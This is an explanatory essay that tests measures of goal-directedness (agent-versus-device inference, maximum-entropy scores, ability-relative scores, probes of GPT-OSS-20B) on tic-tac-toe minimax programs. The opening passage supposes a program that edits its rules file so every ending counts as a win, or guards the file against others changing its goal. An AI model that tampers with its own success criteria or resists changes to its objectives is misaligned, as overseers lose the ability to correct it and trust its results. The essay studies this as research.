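The rule-reading program has a weakness that the fixed-target program lacks. Suppose both programs' models included the file containing the rules and an action that edits it. The fixed-target program would gain nothing from editing the file, because its test for winning is in its own code. The rule-reading program might gain, depending on which rules it uses to judge a predicted ending. If it uses the rules in force when it chooses its move, editing the file doesn't make any ending look better. If it uses the rules that will be in force at the end of the game, its best move is to edit the file so that every ending counts as a win.

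Using the current rules also creates a problem. If the program predicts that its later moves will follow whatever the rules file then contains, it has a reason to stop anyone else from editing the file, much as Omohundro's robot would resist learning to value checkers. The actual rule-reading program neither edits the file nor protects it, because it reads the file before the search begins and has no model of it afterwards.

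## Can pursuit of a goal be measured?

Changing the rules, the board or the scoresheet tests one program in one case at a time. Several researchers have proposed general measures for determining whether, or how far, any system pursues a goal. Most of them start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal to it helps predict what it does, and try to define "helps" mathematically.

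A measure of goal pursuit should roughly match what people already mean by pursuing a goal. Writers on the subject repeatedly name five requirements for pursuing a goal, and a minimax program for tic-tac-toe meets most of them.

| Requirement | How the tic-tac-toe program does |
|---|---|
| Only some utility functions count as goals | Well. Its utility depends only on who won, not on a list of its own moves |
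| Ascribing the goal helps to explain and predict behaviour | Well in the example position, badly on the opening move |
| Behaviour adapts when circumstances change | Well if it reads the rules, partly if its target is fixed |
| The system considers long-term consequences | It looks to the end of the game and no further |
| The system has some competence | Well. It never misses a forced win |

The requirement of far-sightedness comes almost entirely from people in AI safety who worry about systems that plan over long periods. Psychologists don't require it, and a rat that presses a lever for food it will eat a moment later can pass their tests. Far-sightedness may work better as a sign of how much a system's goal could matter than as a condition for having one.

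Competence can mean success or efficiency. A system must succeed at least sometimes, because one that always fails gives no evidence of what its goal is. Beyond that minimum, a weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one. On many accounts, a more goal-directed system also reaches its goal more efficiently. The tic-tac-toe program sometimes delays a win by a turn, which looks inefficient, but its utility doesn't depend on speed. Judging a system's efficiency therefore requires first deciding what its goal is.

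### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device explanation gives the output directly for each input, as a lookup table does. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so the observer averages over each collection, gives the two averages equal credit at the start, and applies Bayes' rule:

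```
P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / (P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device))
```

Here is a simplified version for the example position. Let the agent explanation be a player who wants to win, never makes a mistake, and chooses at random between equally good moves. Let the device explanation predict each move from how often the program has made it before:

```
P(move | device) = (times made before in this position + 1)
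                   / (earlier visits to this position + number of legal moves)
```

The first time the program plays square 3, that move has a probability of 1 under the agent explanation and 1/5 under the device explanation, so the odds are 5 to 1 that the program is an agent. If the program plays 3 again in the same position, the move's probability under the device explanation is 2/6, because it is updated after the first play, and the odds rise to 15 to 1. A new position would have been better evidence than a repeat.

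Now suppose that three in a row loses. The rule-reading program plays 7. The agent explanation gives this a probability of 1/3, because 7, 8 and 9 are equally good. A device explanation that looks only at the board gives it 1/7, so the odds rise again, to 35 to 1. If a lookup table had been playing, it would have chosen 3, to which the agent explanation gives no chance at all. (The agents in the paper make mistakes at an unknown rate, so one such move would count heavily against them without ruling them out.)

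So far the method agrees with the earlier tests, but it has trouble when several moves are equally good. Suppose an observer sees only games from the reversed position, and the program always plays 7 because it tries the squares in order. After three games the agent explanation is slightly ahead, with a probability of 1/27 against 1/35. After four it is slightly behind, with 1/81 against 1/70. The program still avoids 3 and 6 for the same reason, but its goal doesn't explain why it never plays 8 or 9, so each repeated 7 counts further against the agent explanation.

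Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The method compared two explanations of the triangle's movement. The triangle could be a device that reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, or an agent trying to reach one particular balloon. When the triangle ran in circles, the method favoured the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The method also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach.

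Some of the other results depend on which explanations the researchers allowed. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, and the researchers comment that "it wants to avoid walls" is a less appealing explanation than a simple rule for turning. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared these two descriptions. Another triangle, which headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, was classified as a device until the researchers added agents that could switch goals. A triangle that made 100 random moves was rated 92% likely to be a device, mainly because the method's only options are agent and device.

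The method doesn't require the system to search. Orseau and colleagues say that AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests Go moves without looking ahead, strongly invites the description "it wants to win" even though it only reacts to the board. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as "heat if it is too cold". A tic-tac-toe table with 22 entries is probably a similar case.

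The distinction between agents and devices is hard to apply to a program with readable code. One standard method weighs explanations by length, with each extra bit halving an explanation's prior probability. The minimax program's own code is a short rule for turning positions into moves, so it is an excellent device explanation, even though it contains the search and utility function that were supposed to mark an agent. Orseau and colleagues recognise that any agent can be rewritten as a device by including its planner, which adds a fixed length to the description. They suggest also penalising device explanations for computing time. Since agent explanations would not be penalised for planning, everything may then start to look like an agent, so they suggest compensating with a larger penalty on the agents' goals. They acknowledge that the result is subjective. Whether the tic-tac-toe program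 counts as an agent therefore depends on the penalties chosen.

### Would it play differently if its moves did something else?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. The paper also gives an algorithm for identifying agents from data.

This is close to the earlier test in which an umpire erases any X on square 3. Both search programs move elsewhere if the rules they are given include the erasure, but the lookup table doesn't. By this definition, the search programs are agents and the table isn't. All three play ordinary games identically, so a measure based only on ordinary play couldn't distinguish them.

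The definition doesn't specify how the system learns of the change. If the umpire erases the mark without telling anyone, the rule-reading program will play 3 and lose its turn, and will do the same in every later game. It adapts only when the rules it receives change, whereas a person would notice the problem after a game or two. Whether the program counts as an agent therefore depends on whether it is told about the imagined change.

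MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, credit this work as their inspiration but criticise its algorithm for needing someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, which describe how things work rather than what happened on one occasion. In tic-tac-toe, the rule that three in a row wins would be a mechanism, but a row made in one game would not. The same situation can be drawn with or without such variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the algorithm gives a yes or no, because they think agency comes in degrees. They admit that their own score, unlike the older approach, describes behaviour only in the circumstances where someone observed it.

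### Scoring a choice

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps.

1. Choose a utility function and work out the value of each available action.
2. Build a family of predictions, from a player who ignores the utility to one who always maximises it. Each member is as random as it can be for the average utility it achieves, so it assumes nothing else about the player. If V(a) is the value of action a, the family is

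```
P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / sum over actions b of exp(β × V(b))
```

3. Find the β that best predicts what the system really does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this prediction gave to the chosen action, minus the logarithm of the probability from a random guess.

When β is 0, the prediction treats every action as equally likely. As β grows, the prediction concentrates on the best actions. In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (units like bits, but using natural logarithms). A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats.

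In the example position under the ordinary rules, the minimax values are +1 for square 3, 0 for square 6, and −1 for squares 7, 8 and 9. We can treat the move as a single decision with these values as its utilities. The program always plays square 3.

| β | Predicted probability of 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
| Without limit | 1 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |

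The largest number is the program's score. It means that someone who assumes the program is playing to win gives its move five times the probability that a guesser would.

Under the reversed rule, squares 7, 8 and 9 are worth 0 and the other two are worth −1. The prediction gives the three best squares equal probability, so the probability of 7 is at most 1/3, however large β becomes. The score is ln(1/3) − ln(1/5) = ln(5/3), or about 0.51, whether the program always plays 7 or picks one of the three at random.

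The program pursues its goal just as consistently in the second case. It runs the same search on the same utility function and would avoid the two losing squares every time. The score falls because a player choosing at random would pick a good square three times out of five, so picking one is weak evidence of a goal. On an empty board every opening is equally good, so the program scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues present the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and it should be read that way rather than as a measure of how strongly the program pursues its goal.

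The amount of evidence also depends on how many options the program has. If nobody may use square 3, only square 6 saves the game. The program finds it and scores ln 4, or 1.39, because it had only four squares to choose from. This score is slightly lower than in the original position, but the drop doesn't reflect any difference in the program.

### The program that reliably loses

β can also be negative, in which case the prediction favours the worst actions. A system that always picks the single worst action therefore gets the maximum score, just like one that always picks the best. MacDermott and colleagues point this out in a footnote. They defend it on the grounds that the score is meant to show how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and failing every time is no accident either. For anyone who disagrees, they offer a signed version, which makes the score negative if the system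 does worse than random.

The sign makes a large difference for a tic-tac-toe program. The scores below all use the utility of winning under whichever rules apply.

| Program | Rules | Plays | Score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-reading | Ordinary | 3 | 1.61 | +1.61 |
| Rule-reading | Three in a row loses | 7 | 0.51 | +0.51 |
| Fixed-target | Three in a row loses | 3 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
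| One that seeks the worst result | Ordinary | 7 | 0.51 | −0.51 |

When three in a row loses, squares 3 and 6 tie for worst, so a model of someone playing to lose gives 3 a probability of 1/2. The fixed-target program therefore gets ln(5/2), or 0.92. Without the sign, the fixed-target program appears to pursue victory in the reversed game more strongly than the rule-reading program, although it loses at once and the rule-reading program draws. The signed version is therefore better for judging whether a program is trying to win.

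Multiplying the utility by any number except 0, including −1, doesn't change the unsigned score. The score is therefore the same for a program that maximises a utility and one that minimises its negative, as it should be.

### Easier goals and narrower ones

An experimenter who doesn't know the utility can try many and keep the one with the highest score. The choice of utilities has to be limited, though, because MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions. Shah's twitching robot raises the same problem. They avoid it by scoring goals about something other than the system's actions, such as where a mouse ends up.

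One test of the score used a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff between the start and the goal and a wind that sometimes blows the player towards the cliff. When the goal was a single square, a player with the best possible policy scored 37.8 for pursuing it. When any of three squares would do, the best player scored only 16.8, and with four it scored 18.9. But a search over other utilities repeatedly found some that scored between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so "reach the nearest ones" predicted its path better than its actual goal did.

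A similar problem arises in the position where X can win at once on 9 or a turn later on 4, 6 or 7. The only other open square, 8, does not win. A program that plays 9 scores ln(5/4), or 0.22, for the goal of winning and 1.61 for the goal of winning as soon as possible. If it plays 9 only because it tries the squares in descending order from 9, it gets the higher score for a goal it isn't pursuing. An experimenter would discover this by turning the board around, but not by calculating the score more carefully.

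MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for some utility function over the earlier outcome as for any over the later one. Suppose the program can change the scoresheet only by changing the final board. Then it will score at least as high for some utility function over the board as for any over the scoresheet, even if it was built only to optimize the scoresheet. It can score higher for the scoresheet only if it has another way to affect the scoresheet.

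A lookup table copied from the program gets the same scores as the program for ordinary play, because the calculation uses only moves and their values. The paper lists this kind of problem as a limitation and suggests that scoring behaviour after deliberate changes might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. The comparison in the table of three builds was an informal version of this test.

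### Mice without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism at this score. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse desperately looking for cheese behaves no better than one wandering about. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

The score partly addresses this. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system gets 0 for any utility it can't affect, so neither mouse gets credit for pursuing something out of reach. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but 0 is the correct score if we read it as a measure of evidence for the goal rather than devotion to it. The tic-tac-toe program likewise scores 0, whatever it does, after X has made a mistake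 and every remaining move loses against good play, so an experimenter should test it in other positions.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer in general. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any piece, or it might settle for owning the cheese and eating it tomorrow. One can keep adding conditions, and many of the resulting goals predict the same steps through the maze. A score can compare two descriptions that somebody has written down, as it did with winning and winning soon, but it can't produce the descriptions. For the tic-tac-toe program, the coded utility already provides one.

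They also argue that any score depends on the formal model behind it. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams describe one decision-maker in an environment that makes no decisions. If a second mouse wants the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the researcher has to make assumptions about how the mice reason about each other. The methods for handling this quickly become impractical because they require too much computation.

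Tic-tac-toe has two players, so the objection applies to it directly. The calculations above avoided the problem by assuming that O replies perfectly. This assumption hardly matters in the example position, because 3 is the best move against any opponent. It matters a great deal in the lost position from earlier, where X holds 1, 2 and 8, O holds 3, 4 and 5, and a program that tries the squares from 9 down plays 9. Against a perfect O, all three moves lose, so the score is 0 and the move provides no evidence. Against an O who moves at random, 9 is the only move that is certain to lose, so the signed score is −ln 3, or −1.10, which is the strongest possible evidence of playing to lose.

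The code determines which number to use by taking the minimum over O's replies, and this can't be seen from the board. The objection therefore succeeds against scoring a system from the outside, but it has less force when we can inspect the system's assumptions about its opponent.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a separate argument against looking inside trained networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They acknowledge that the classifier may have been the wrong kind. Running each network on examples from the two tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned, so the weights very likely contained that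 information in some form.

Their conclusion is milder than their title suggests, because they accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather study goal-directed behaviour by watching several agents interact in realistic simulations, though they concede that a simulation may stop resembling the world it was built to imitate.

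### Unwilling or unable?

A program may do badly because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a system achieves with what it could have achieved:

```
GD = (actual result − random result)
     / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)
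```

A system that fully uses its abilities, however limited, scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the system's abilities.

Researchers gave language models simple tasks with three to five blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of about 10%, and the researchers told it that repeated measurements would help. To find out how well a model could measure, they gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest.

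For example, two blocks picked at random average 15 cm together. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, it had to carry out its plan step by step while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

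Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then took only one measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. Neither could do the planning task perfectly, but both did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the other models when building was the last step of a larger task.

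The models ranked similarly from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

A low score can have other explanations. A model may have learned in training to keep its answers short, in which case it is putting that goal ahead of building the tower. It may also fail to see how the small tasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in the tasks with two towers all of them needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

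The same formula gives different scores to two programs from the section on limited search. Square 3 is closed, 6 draws, and the other three squares lose, so a random choice averages −3/4. A program with a coded utility that looks two half-moves ahead plays 6 and scores 1. The program that only counts marks in the bottom row plays 7 even when it searches to the end of the game. Its search is deep enough to find every loss, so the best result available to it is 0, and it scores (−1 + 3/4)/(0 + 3/4), or −1/3. This score is right because the program is able to find the draw but has a different goal.

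The formula is undefined in a position where every move loses, because the best possible result and the random result are equal, so it divides 0 by 0. Anyone using it must also specify the system's abilities. These have to be estimated from other tasks for a language model, but for a minimax program one can directly check how far it searches.

### Reading a network's map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the problem of ability differently, by asking whether a system's mistakes make sense given what it believes. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal in grids from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with the whole grid in view.

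The model did worse in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so it wasn't relying on habits such as moving right. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect it learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. A rule-reading minimax program wouldn't do this, because a key with no effect on the result wouldn't change any value in its search.

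The researchers then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and it identified around 70% of the squares correctly. The reconstructed maps were vague about walls but usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

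That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a fairly open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on some other map. In mazes, where usually only one direction is right, the figure was 37%. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstructed map did, which is odd if the map shows what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they had reduced a blurred map to single positions. Allowing several candidate positions improved the predictions, but it also lets more moves count as correct.

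They also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they did it in every layer at once, at the points where the model reads the grid or is about to answer. They say plainly that the causal link between the map and the moves remains to be shown. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* makes a related proposal, calling for interventions that distinguish an appearance of goals from mechanisms that store information about them. (That paper covers simple physical systems and living organisms as well as AI.)

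### What a score adds when the code is readable

For the tic-tac-toe program, we can look up every quantity that these researchers had to estimate. Its map is the board in memory. When someone typed in the wrong board, the program played 7, which was the best move on that board but a mistake on the real one. Its search depth is a number in the code, and changing its utility takes one edit. No score could overturn what these facts show about how the program chooses its moves.

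An experimenter can still use scores to design a test, by calculating before the program runs how strongly each position would separate two goals. In the ordinary example position, square 3 scores 1.61 both for winning and for completing a row, so watching the program play there would not help distinguish the two goals. Under the reversed rule, square 3 scores +1.61 for completing a row and −0.92 for winning. For a chess program with thousands of lines of code, this kind of calculation could also reveal an error that someone reading the code had missed.

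Minimax programs can also help researchers test measures of goal pursuit. Nobody knows for certain what GPT-OSS-20B is pursuing, so nobody can say whether a score for it is correct. A minimax program's goal is in its code, so researchers can check a measure's result against it. The unsigned score fails in the reversed game, and the agent explanation does less well when a program always breaks ties the same way. Researchers could find such faults on a nine-square board before applying a measure to a network that no one can read.
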